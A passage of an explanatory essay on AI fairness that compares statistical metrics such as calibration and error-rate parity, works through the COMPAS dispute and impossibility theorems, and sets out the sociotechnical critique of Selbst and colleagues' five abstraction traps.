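# Sociotechnical and Through-Life Approaches to AI Fairness, and Their Case Against Purely Statistical Methods

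## What statistical fairness methods measure

AI fairness is the study of whether AI systems treat groups of people justly, and how to change the systems that do not. Most of the field's work concerns predictive systems, which estimate something unknown about a person from records of what happened to other people. A bank may use one to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, and a court may use one to estimate whether police will arrest a defendant again.

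The statistical approach assesses such a system by its outputs alone. An analyst splits the outputs by group, computes a few rates for each group, and treats a gap between the rates as a sign of unfairness. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces the approach to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests proposed several definitions of fairness and showed that they could not all hold at once. Today's critics argue that the approach is too narrow and covers too short a period. Whether they are right depends largely on what the rates count.

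### From a score to a table of errors

The developers of a predictive system first choose a prediction target, the recorded quantity they train the model to predict. It often stands in for what the users care about. A court cares about future crime, but nobody has a full record of crime, so the target is usually a new arrest. CCC's *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019), the report of a workshop at Harvard, calls arrest a poor and possibly biased proxy for the underlying act.

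The trained model gives each person a score. Someone then picks a threshold, and the system flags everyone who scores above it. A lower threshold catches more of the people for whom the outcome will come true, and it also flags more people for whom it won't. Once the outcomes are in, everyone falls into one of four boxes, which together make up the confusion matrix:

| | Outcome happened | Outcome did not happen |
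|---|---|---|
| Flagged | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Not flagged | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Four rates come out of this table.

- The true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flagged. The false negative rate, FNR, is the rest: 1 − TPR.
- The false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flagged anyway.
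- The positive predictive value, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flags that turned out right.
- The base rate, p, is the share of the whole group for whom the outcome came true: TP + FN, divided by everyone.

The base rate describes the group and the records kept about that group, so unlike the other three, it does not change with the threshold.

A fairness metric compares such rates across protected groups. Members of a protected group share a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, and law or morality restricts unequal treatment based on it. The analyst needs a separate confusion matrix for each group, and so must know which group each person belongs to. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe point out in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that collecting this information may be illegal.

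### The metrics

Call the two groups a and b.

Statistical parity requires the system to flag or select each group at the same rate: Pr(flagged | a) = Pr(flagged | b). An analyst can check it without knowing outcomes, such as who repaid or who reoffended. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) gives this as the reason many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it. US employment guidelines contain a loose version, the four-fifths rule, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

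Error-rate parity requires groups a and b to have equal false positive rates, FPR(a) = FPR(b), and equal false negative rates, FNR(a) = FNR(b). It reflects the standpoint of the person being assessed, who wants to know how likely the system is to misjudge someone like them.

Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same probability of the outcome in every group: Pr(outcome | score s, a) = Pr(outcome | score s, b), for every s. Predictive parity applies the same requirement to the flag instead of the score: PPV(a) = PPV(b). *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) explains that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity at a particular threshold, because one group's flagged members may score just above it while the other's score far above it.

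Individual fairness drops groups and requires that similar people receive similar predictions, which leaves someone to decide what counts as similar.

Which of these measures matters most depends on the decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plausibly matches some decisions to measures. If a screening test only triggers a second look, the main concern is the people it misses, so equal false negative rates may be the right requirement. In detention decisions, the grave error is a false positive, because it means holding a person who would not have offended. A physician who applies one threshold to all patients can use the score only if it is calibrated.

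### Where developers correct a model

When a metric shows a gap, standard methods intervene at one of three points. Some alter the data before the model is trained, for instance by removing information that reveals group membership. Others alter the training objective, the quantity that the learning algorithm optimises, by adding a penalty for the gap or forbidding gaps above a set size. The remaining methods leave the model as it is and adjust its outputs. A developer can give each group its own threshold, which can equalise error rates, or can add a hard-coded rule. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hiring tool that must pick a woman for every man it picks.

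In each case the developer needs to have chosen a metric first, and that choice turned out to be harder than it looked.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute over the choice began in May 2016 with ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a news investigation of COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to US courts. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters took 7,214 defendants from Broward County, Florida, counted every medium or high score as a flag, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of the Black defendants and 23% of the white ones. Among those with a new arrest, it had rated 28% of the Black defendants and 48% of the white ones low risk. Northpointe replied that a flag meant about the same for both groups, and ProPublica's own table supports this, since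 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants had a new arrest. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reanalyzed the data and found similar rearrest rates for white and Black defendants within each risk band (29% and 35% at low risk, 53% and 56% at medium, 73% and 75% at high). ProPublica answered that this was the perspective of the judges who use the score, and that a defendant whom it wrongly flags would see it very differently. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in the reporters' data set that had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36% to 45%, which distorts the predictive values but barely affects the false positive and false negative rates. ProPublica had correctly shown that COMPAS failed error-rate parity, and its critics had correctly shown that the score roughly satisfied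 calibration and predictive parity.

### Why the metrics conflict

They could both be right because the rates are tied together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The outcome comes true for pN of them, and the system catches a share TPR of those, so

TP = TPR × pN.

By the definition of PPV, every true positive brings with it a fixed number of false ones:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV.

The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome did not come true. Putting the pieces together gives the identity that Chouldechova published:

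FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different values of p, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Two groups have 1,000 members each and base rates of 50% and 20%. In both groups, the system catches 80% of true cases and 80% of its flags are right.

| | Group A | Group B |
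|---|---|---|
| Outcome happens | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (TPR 80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged (PPV 80%) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Outcome does not happen | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Among people who would not have had the outcome, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B. The system also fails statistical parity, since it flags half of one group and a fifth of the other.

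The developers could close the gap in false positive rates by letting group B's rate rise to 20%. Group B would then get 160 wrong flags and 160 right ones, so only half its flags would be correct. Alternatively, they could lower group A's rate to 5% while keeping its flags 80% accurate. Group A would then get only 25 wrong flags and 100 right ones, and the system would miss 400 of its 500 true cases. Each change equalizes the false positive rates but creates a gap in another measure, which is why *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns against judging a correction by a single metric.

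The same arithmetic accounts for much of the COMPAS gap. In ProPublica's uncorrected data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and TPR for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false positive rate for white defendants would have risen from 23% to about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants.

Chouldechova's identity concerns yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the matching result for scores. They ask for calibration in the strict sense (of the people who score 0.7, 70% have the outcome, in each group), and for two balance conditions: people with the outcome should have the same average score in both groups, and so should people without it. The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the average score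 in a group equals its base rate. Write y for the average score of people with the outcome and x for that of people without it. Then (1 − p)x + py = p, or

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y).

Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. If the groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ between groups, a score can satisfy both statistical parity and error-rate parity only if it carries no information about the outcome. They also prove that a score can never satisfy both statistical parity and calibration in this case, because statistical parity requires the groups' average scores to be equal, while calibration requires each group's average score to match its base rate.

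Kleinberg and colleagues note that the theorem holds however the scores are produced, so it would also apply to a panel of judges estimating risk by hand.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem applies only when base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, so describing these results as "the impossibility of fairness", as people often do, overstates them. For yes-or-no flags, the conflict can disappear even without perfect prediction. If a system never flags anyone wrongly, PPV is 1 and the identity gives a false positive rate of zero in both groups, whatever their base rates. The system can still miss true cases, and if it misses the same share in each group, it satisfies both error-rate parity and predictive parity.

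The theorem also allows one gap to narrow without another widening. If a better model raised PPV from 80% to 90% in both groups of the invented example, with TPR unchanged, the false positive rates would fall to about 9% and 2%. The gap between them would shrink from 15 points to under 7, and no other gap would open.

The theorem also concerns exact equality, which practitioners rarely demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that many combinations of rates remain possible if FPR, FNR and PPV may each differ by up to five percentage points between groups, as long as base rates lie less than 20 points apart. They then searched five real data sets for selections of people that met such constraints, and found them for many prediction tasks but not all. In Ukrainian school examination data, no selection of any size met the constraints for the German test,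 where the base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban candidates. This is good evidence that the conflict is often milder in practice than in theory. However, the search used the true outcomes, so it shows only that fair selections exist. A model that has to predict the outcomes may not be able to find them.

Another assumption is that base rates are fixed. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) lets people change their behavior in response to the decision rule, and constructs cases in which error-rate parity and predictive parity both hold even though the groups face quite different circumstances.

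Smola and Smola's main theorem states that if the data of two groups differ at all, a system can pass any finite checklist of metrics and still fail another metric, even when base rates are equal. The theorem is correct but easy to read too much into, because any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential violation, and many such differences would not strike anyone as unfair.

### Scope and timing

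These calculations all start from a finished set of predictions. Critics of the statistical approach ask two questions about what lies outside that set.

One question is whether an assessment of fairness should cover only the model or also the people, procedures and institutions around it. For COMPAS, the wider assessment would include what judges did with the scores and the police arrest decisions that produced the 51% and 39% figures. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, traces the impossibility results to analysing decision procedures in isolation.

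The other question is whether to assess fairness at one moment or at every stage of a system's life. Kaas and colleagues, who raise both questions, observe that most work on AI fairness assumes a check shortly before or immediately after deployment. ProPublica's figures describe people whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014. A court still using the score years later could not tell from those figures whether the gap had closed or grown.

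## The case for statistical methods

A single decision rarely shows whether a system is unfair. A defendant whom COMPAS flagged but who was never arrested again could not tell from one score whether it was an isolated error or part of a pattern. ProPublica's reporters used metrics to find a pattern without seeing the proprietary formula. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, counts this among the attractions of metrics, since an outsider can compute them from only the predictions and the outcomes.

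An analyst can compute the same rates for human decisions, which matters because a model usually replaces or assists people who also make mistakes. CCC cites a company where automated résumé screening reduced discrimination against non-traditional candidates, and a simulation in which judges using risk scores produced smaller racial disparities than judges deciding alone. A model can therefore fail a fairness metric and still improve on current practice, but analysts must measure both to establish this.

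Metrics also connect to the law. The four-fifths rule is part of the US doctrine of disparate impact, which restricts practices that burden a protected group without good reason, regardless of intent. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, trace the doctrine to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company promoted only employees with a high school diploma, which excluded most of its Black workers. The Court found that the diploma had little to do with job performance and ruled the requirement illegal. The doctrine allows an employer to justify a gap between groups, so the same disparity would have been lawful if the job had really required a diploma.

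Kaas and colleagues accept that fairness lends itself to mathematical treatment, that developers can then correct problems by technical means, and that quantification can be "a powerful means of justification or assurance". But they object to relying on metrics alone, partly because a developer can game them by selecting people from a group just to make the numbers match.

### Evidence, necessity and sufficiency

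Arguments about fairness metrics often conflate three claims. The first is that a gap in a metric is evidence of unfairness. The second is that satisfying the metric is necessary for fairness, so any system with a gap is unfair. The third is that satisfying it is sufficient, so any system without a gap is fair. A person can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

Sufficiency is the easiest to refute. In the first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants. The bank scores people by neighborhood and ignores their income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants from the same neighborhood default at the same rate, the scores are calibrated. The bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in neighborhoods with high default rates.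 This is close to redlining, which is illegal in US banking.

Necessity takes more work to assess, and Hedden's argument against it has become the standard one.

### People and coins

Hedden considers one kind of unfairness, which is unfairness to individuals in virtue of their membership in a group. The argument concerns predictions, and only secondarily the decisions that people base on them. It has three premises:

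1. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, that criterion is not necessary for fairness.
2. A certain algorithm for predicting coin flips is perfectly fair.
3. That algorithm can violate ten of the eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed.

In the example, each person receives a random biased coin, labeled with its true chance of landing heads, and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. To predict whose coin will land heads, the algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

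Suppose room A has 12 people with coins labeled 0.75 and 8 with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has 10 with coins labeled 0.6 and 10 with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land in exact proportion to their labels, the results are as follows.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (coin lands heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
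| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Average score of people whose coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Every criterion except calibration fails, including statistical parity, error-rate parity and predictive parity. Calibration holds because a coin with a score of 0.75 has a 75% chance of landing heads in either room. The gaps between the rooms arise because room A has more clear cases and room B has more close calls. The impossibility theorems cannot explain these gaps, since the base rates are equal.

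The argument depends mostly on the premise that the algorithm is fair. Hedden defends this premise by pointing out that the algorithm ignores the rooms, that the label is clearly the right basis for a prediction, and that no other algorithm could predict better. Hedden adds that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, the algorithm would still treat nobody differently because of their room. This is a reply to the possible objection that predictions about coins cannot be unfair because nothing depends on them.

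Hedden admits that rooms, unlike races or sexes, have no history of oppression and no influence on the coins, and that real groups with equal base rates probably have more similar risks than these two rooms. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires a criterion to be met. It does not refute the weaker claim, which Hedden allows, that violating a criterion may be prima facie evidence of unfairness.

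The example does not rule out calibration as a condition of fairness, and Hedden gives a separate reason to take it seriously, which is that without it the same score would be evidence of different risks depending on a person's group. But Hedden says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, and *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* denies that it is. It argues that people do not regard a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring as unfair bias, and that there is no good reason to judge algorithms differently.

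Calibration also depends on which groups an analyst compares. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and colleagues show that it was not calibrated by sex. Women with a score of seven reoffended about 55% of the time, roughly as often as men with a score of five, while men with a score of seven reoffended about 65% of the time. The obvious fix is to let the model use sex, as Wisconsin's risk tools do, but many people think that fairness requires ignoring sex. Hedden finds the same conflict in a version of the coin example where the coins have no labels and everyone knows only that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A calibrated score then has to use the room. Hedden would rather drop the rule against using group membership than give up calibration.

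### The reply that people are not coins

Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that the example leaves out something morally important. A prediction about a coin can rest on repeated tosses of that coin alone, but a defendant's life can't be rerun, so a risk model has to estimate what one person will do from what similar people did. They hold that fairness may demand more of such predictions because these predictions judge someone partly by the conduct of others. Hertweck (2023), a co-author, accepts in a summary of the paper that Hedden's argument is correct, but denies that it applies to most machine learning.

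This distinction is real, but it doesn't re-establish that the criteria are necessary for fairness. Hertweck acknowledges that it is undetermined whether any of them are necessary for predictions based on other people's data. Hedden's second version of the example also partly anticipates the reply. In it, borrowers are divided at random between two rooms, and any well-calibrated model, using any features, predicts whether they will default on their loans. The metrics may again differ between the rooms, yet the model is not unfair to anyone because of their room. The model in this version could have learned from thousands of other borrowers.

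The second version is weaker when the groups are large, though. Random assignment can easily produce large gaps between rooms of 20 people, but almost never between rooms of several thousand. Luck is therefore not a plausible explanation for a large gap between large groups, such as the one in Broward County, and the gap is good evidence that the groups differ in some way that affects the predictions. That difference may or may not involve unfairness, and the main innocent explanation is infra-marginality.

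### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and colleagues explain the problem with screening for diabetes. Suppose a blood test costs a patient c, counting money, time and discomfort, and early treatment is worth b to a patient who has the disease. For a patient whose risk is r, the expected gain from the test is rb − c, which is positive when

r > c/b.

If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, doctors should screen everyone whose risk exceeds 2%. This rule is the same for all patients, and each of them does better under it than under any other rule.

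Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a recommended diabetes screening threshold of 1.5% to risk estimates from a survey of about 15,000 US adults. In these data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans have diabetes. Using the same threshold for both groups would send 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans for screening, which violates statistical parity. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, so false positive rates also differ.

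A hospital could reach statistical parity, screening 75% of each group, by raising the risk threshold for screening to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans. This would make members of both groups worse off, because Asian Americans with a risk of 2% would miss a test they should have, and white Americans with a risk of 1.2% would undergo a test that isn't worthwhile for them.

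Marginal patients are those at the threshold, where a doctor is indifferent between testing and not testing. A single threshold treats marginal patients from every group alike. False positive rates average over everyone above the threshold, so they vary with the spread of risk in each group even when the standard is the same. Economists call such rates infra-marginal, and they encountered this problem earlier in tests for discrimination by human decision-makers. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best threshold policy violates both statistical parity and equality of false positive rates.

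Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument is convincing for diabetes, where the costs are similar for everyone and a blood test establishes who has the disease, but it is weaker for COMPAS. They warn that police arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same offenses, especially minor drug crimes. A model trained on arrests can then overstate the risk of Black defendants, and a single threshold on its scores will in effect hold them to a harsher standard. They suggest predicting arrests for violent crime instead, where researchers believe the distortion is smaller. Infra-marginality could explain the whole gap in COMPAS's false positive rates only if arrests measured crime equally well in both groups.

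People's intuitions about gaps also seem to depend on what they think caused them. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people to rate hypothetical systems for detecting cancer in two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they learned that separate models for each group performed equally well, or when they had no information about how well those models performed. When the separate models' performance differed, participants tended to rate a single system for both groups as fairer if it preserved the difference. Tong and colleagues recruited largely through a university's computing department and data science groups, so the general public may see it differently.

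### Weighing consequences

Fairness constraints can lead to worse results on every goal, even where people disagree about how to balance those goals. Corbett-Davies and colleagues showed this with a simulated college that had a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The admissions committee wanted a class that was both diverse and academically prepared, but its members disagreed about the balance. The researchers imposed five definitions of fairness that depend on cause and effect, such as how an applicant would have fared had their race been different. Under each definition, every permitted policy was worse on both goals than some policy that the definition ruled out. Two of the definitions permitted only a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance.

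They then proved similar results for almost any pool of applicants, including one for error-rate parity. Roughly, the reason is that a college with two groups of applicants has only two admission thresholds to set. The number of places fixes one relation between them, and equal false positive rates fix another. Together these determine both thresholds, so the false negative rates would be equal only by coincidence. For the same reason, the result does not cover statistical parity alone or equal false positive rates alone, and a college can sometimes satisfy one of these without sacrificing both goals.

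Corbett-Davies and colleagues want institutions to state the costs and benefits of their decisions and choose the policy with the best results. In the bail example of Corbett-Davies and Goel, a judge who thinks that preventing a crime does twice as much good as detaining someone does harm should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50%. The method can justify different thresholds for different groups. If detention did more social harm in Black communities, that would be a reason to set a higher threshold for Black defendants. A lender might also set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth over time.

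Corbett-Davies and colleagues concede that the method is hard to apply and does not scale easily, whereas someone with little knowledge of the field can use software to check a metric on any model. The method also requires someone to decide how much a month in jail harms the person who serves it. Two officials who disagree about that will detain different people given the same scores, and they could not settle who is right by collecting more data.

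### Audits that allow for uncertainty

Other researchers are improving how auditors determine whether the numbers differ, rather than questioning which numbers should be equal. In a doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) objects that a typical audit computes one figure and compares it with a fixed cutoff, without allowing for chance.

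An invented example with the four-fifths rule illustrates the problem. An employer selects 50% of 2,000 younger men and 19 of 50 older women, or 38%. The ratio is 0.76, so the employer fails the rule. But the gap of 12 points is only about 1.7 times its standard error, short of the 1.96 that statisticians conventionally require, so it may be noise. A second employer selects 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, which passes, although the gap is more than 11 times its standard error and almost certainly reflects a real disparity that affects hundreds of women.

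Ferrara uses the Wald test for large groups, which is based on dividing a gap by its standard error. The test is unreliable for small groups, so Ferrara uses Bayesian inference for those, calculating how plausible each possible size of gap is, given the data. The method also identifies a "no-power zone" of groups too small for an audit to detect a disparity of a given size. For example, an audit that includes 50 older women would usually miss a real gap of 10 points. An auditor who finds no disparity in such a group has not shown that the system is fair to its members. The problem grows as auditors combine characteristics such as race, sex and age, because each added characteristic leaves fewer people to compare.

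Ferrara also tries to separate bias from legitimate causes of a gap. A ranking of job applicants may place women lower because it penalizes women, or because it rewards a qualification that fewer women in the pool have. Ferrara's test for this, CONDOR, needs no access to the ranking formula. It removes whatever the relevant qualifications can explain from both the ranking and the applicants' sex, then checks whether the remainders are related. If they are, women probably rank lower than men with the same qualifications. That conclusion depends on the auditor having included every qualification that matters, and on those qualifications being fair to use. If a university unjustly turned women away, a test that adjusts for degrees will treat the resulting gap as legitimate.

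Another of Ferrara's methods, the Equal Treatment Inspector, is meant to detect unequal treatment hidden by equal outcomes. For example, a model might favor women on one feature and penalize them on another, so that the effects cancel out. The inspector calculates how much each feature contributed to each prediction, then trains a second model to guess people's group from those contributions alone. If the second model guesses better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. That conclusion is too strong if "differently" means unfairly. In Hedden's example, every label appears in only one room, so the second model could identify everyone's room perfectly, even though the algorithm reads all the labels in the same way. The inspector is better understood as a tool for finding differences that someone then has to explain.

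### What defenders of metrics can concede

A defender of metrics can agree with the critics that fairness involves much more than a model. Hedden says that when a fair algorithm leads to unjust results, the fault may lie in the background conditions of society or in how people act on the predictions, and the best remedy may be to change those. Hedden gives the analogy of a city that introduces a congestion charge and worries about its effect on poorer drivers. The city could exempt them, but it would do better to keep the charge and cut their income tax, because one policy need not serve every goal. Hedden adds that the better remedy is sometimes politically impossible, and then there can be good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

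Even if we accept this, developers remain responsible for the model. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) argue that predictive models can themselves be just or unjust, separately from the decisions people make with them. They reject both the view that engineers should try to build just societies and the view that engineers should care only about performance.

Defenders can also concede that metrics on a model's outputs do not cover the police, the judges or later years of use. That is a reason to collect more data and measure other things, such as the judges' final decisions. A county that responds to biased arrest data by reforming its police will still need to compare arrest rates before and after the reform to find out whether it worked.

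## The sociotechnical position: fairness belongs to the whole decision system

Sociotechnical critics argue that fairness is not a property a model can have by itself. This goes further than saying that a court might use a fair model unfairly, which defenders of metrics can accept. The best-known version of the argument is *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019). Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, two computer scientists who co-wrote the paper, had earlier helped turn the four-fifths rule into a formula, and the paper uses that formula as an example of what goes wrong.

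### The category-error argument

Computer science students learn early to use abstraction. A programmer describes a component only by what goes in, what comes out and how the two are related. Whoever builds the component can then ignore where the inputs come from and what people do with the outputs. Fairness metrics apply this habit to predictive models, and Selbst and colleagues think that it fails there. Their argument runs as follows:

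1. Fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice.
2. A model is only a technical part of such a system.
3. Therefore, to call a model fair apart from its social context is a category error.

A category error ascribes to something a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs.

The conclusion needs one more premise, that fairness is a property the whole decision system can have but its parts cannot. Some properties belong to both a whole and its parts, as when a red wall is made of red bricks. Others belong only to the whole, such as winning a football match, which a team can do but a goalkeeper alone cannot.

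The conclusion could mean that the word "fair" never applies to a model, or, more moderately, that nobody can tell whether a model is fair without knowing about the system around it. Selbst and colleagues argue mostly from what analysts miss when they ignore that system, which supports the moderate reading better than the strong one. The moderate reading is still enough to reject the statistical approach, which assesses a model by its outputs alone.

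### Three frames

Selbst and colleagues describe three ways of drawing the boundary around what an analyst assesses.

The algorithmic frame contains only the model. Developers have already decided how to represent people as data and which outcome to predict. Fairness cannot be defined within this frame because the only goal is to match the recorded outcomes as accurately as possible.

The data frame also includes the model's inputs and outputs, so an analyst can ask whether the training data are biased or whether error rates differ between protected groups. Most research on fair machine learning uses this frame, as do all the metrics and corrections described so far.

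The sociotechnical frame adds the people and institutions that act on a model's outputs. For example, a tool may score a defendant's risk of missing a court date, and a judge then considers that score when deciding whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness depends on the court's decision, so researchers must include the judge in their analysis.

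*Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018), a catalogue of the assumptions behind fairness research, observes that technical work usually takes three things as given: the social goal of using a model, the set of people subject to the decision, and the options open to the decision-maker. Someone chose each of these. Researchers who leave those choices out replace the question of whether a policy is desirable with the easier question of whether a model of one outcome has the right properties.

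### The framing trap

Selbst and colleagues identify five "traps" that follow from abstracting too much away. One of them, the framing trap, is the failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold.

A vendor might guarantee that if a court uses certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparities in treatment will stay below some limit. The guarantee assumes that judges follow the tool, but in practice some ignore it and others depart from it in biased ways. Suppose a tool satisfies statistical parity by recommending detention for 300 of 1,000 Black defendants and 300 of 1,000 white defendants. If judges follow every recommendation except that they release 100 of the white defendants it flagged, the court will detain 30% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants.

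The proposed remedy is heterogeneous engineering, the sociologist John Law's term for designing for the human and technical parts of a system together. A mobile phone depends on networks, power supplies, companies, regulators and standards bodies, and a company that designed one without considering data plans would fail. For a risk tool, this means finding out how judges use scores before promising anything about the results.

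### The portability trap

Programmers value reusable code, and machine learning encourages reuse by grouping problems according to their mathematical form. Predicting who will reoffend, who will default on a loan and who will be a bad employee are all classification problems, so the same software can handle all three. Fairness researchers also design for reuse, and some have built a "fair wrapper" that a developer can put around any classifier.

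Every correction relies on assumptions about the world. One common assumption is that the data are close to the facts that matter. Another is that the groups are alike in the relevant respect, so any gap between them in the data is a distortion. Which assumption suits Broward County depends on how much its arrest records reflect policing rather than crime, and no software package can determine that.

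Selbst and colleagues compare this with a case that the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. French engineers developed light bulbs and generators that failed when a development project brought the equipment to West Africa. The engineers had assumed different electrical standards, and had not considered how villagers might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Akrich called such built-in expectations about use "scripts". The remedy for fairness tools is to write the script down, by documenting the intended uses and their limits, and to assume that even software labeled fair may need changes in a new place. Methods that adapt a model to new data help only partly, because they represent a change of context only as a change in the statistics. The remedy is harder to apply to general-purpose models, which have no single intended use.

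### The formalism trap

A developer falls into the formalism trap by treating a mathematical definition as the full meaning of fairness. This is a problem partly because definitions can conflict, and a developer cannot choose between them by mathematics alone. The choice depends on a moral judgment about which error is worse in the particular setting.

Selbst and colleagues also doubt that any formula could capture fairness, and they give three reasons:

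- Fairness is partly procedural. US law forbids an employer to fire someone because of race, but usually allows the employer to fire the same person for another reason, although the outcome is identical. Even the four-fifths rule only opens an inquiry. If the employer justifies the gap, the plaintiff may still show that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that discriminates less.
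- It is contextual. People draw distinctions all the time, and only knowledge of a particular society explains why some of them are wrongful.
- It is contestable. Courts, legislatures and campaigners keep changing what counts as discrimination, and a developer who fixes one definition in code takes a side without any public process.

Selbst and colleagues base their remedy on a theory of how technologies develop, by the sociologist Trevor Pinch and the historian Wiebe Bijker. According to the theory, a new technology at first means different things to different groups, each with its own idea of the problem. Eventually one version prevails and debate ends. This can happen because the technology solved the problem, or because influential people redefined the problem to suit a solution they already had. Selbst and colleagues fear that the idea that fairness can be defined mathematically will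 prevail in the second way. They don't reject formulas, but they want developers to ask whose problem a formula solves, seek out people who have had no say, and give defense lawyers a formal way to contest a score.

### The ripple effect trap

A new tool changes the behavior of the people around it. Judges might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it because a private company produced it, and the same judge may respond differently after seeing hundreds of scores. Defendants may respond too. COMPAS drew partly on a questionnaire that asked, for instance, how many of a person's friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses how the answer will be used has a reason to lie, and a model built on honest answers will then score people inaccurately.

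A tool can change an institution's goals. Criminal lawyers recognize at least seven purposes of punishment, including deterrence, retribution and rehabilitation. A risk score measures only how dangerous someone is, and a judge who has a score for danger but none for rehabilitation may start to give danger more weight.

Some such effects are familiar, though nobody can foresee them all. The sociologist Steve Barley studied two otherwise identical hospitals that introduced CT scanners, and found that radiologists and technicians used the machines in an existing struggle with each other. Selbst and colleagues recommend pilot studies, which might reveal whether judges will follow a tool, and "what if" exercises. For example, a county could consider what would happen if it adopted a tool to release more people and a newly elected government then used it to keep them in jail.

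### The solutionism trap

The remaining trap is overlooking that the best solution may involve no new technology. A team that begins with a model can expand its analysis to include judges, police and defendants without ever considering whether to build the model at all. Selbst and colleagues think building is a mistake when people disagree too deeply about fairness, or change their minds about it too often, to settle on a definition. They also think it is a mistake when the social setting is so complicated that a rough model is as likely to do harm as good.

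A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could presume release for everyone charged with a nonviolent crime. A designer should compare a risk tool with that policy, with the judges' existing practice, and with other tools. Sometimes the decision to use a tool has already been made, as in Pennsylvania, where the law requires a risk assessment for sentencing. The designer then has to deal with the other four traps.

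The five traps persuasively describe what can go wrong, but most of the pretrial cases are hypothetical, and Selbst and colleagues do not estimate how often any of the traps causes harm. A ripple effect could also be good, since a score might make an erratic judge more consistent. Their argument therefore justifies investigating the setting in which a model is used, but does not by itself show that the model's fairness metrics are misleading.

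### Fair procedures and fair treatment

The claim that fairness is more than a pattern of outcomes has support in social science. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues, 2026) defines three kinds of justice that social scientists commonly distinguish. Distributive justice concerns whether outcomes follow an accepted standard, such as equality or need. Procedural justice concerns whether the process is transparent, consistent and impartial. Interactional justice concerns whether people receive respect and an adequate explanation. Fairness metrics mostly address the distribution of outcomes.

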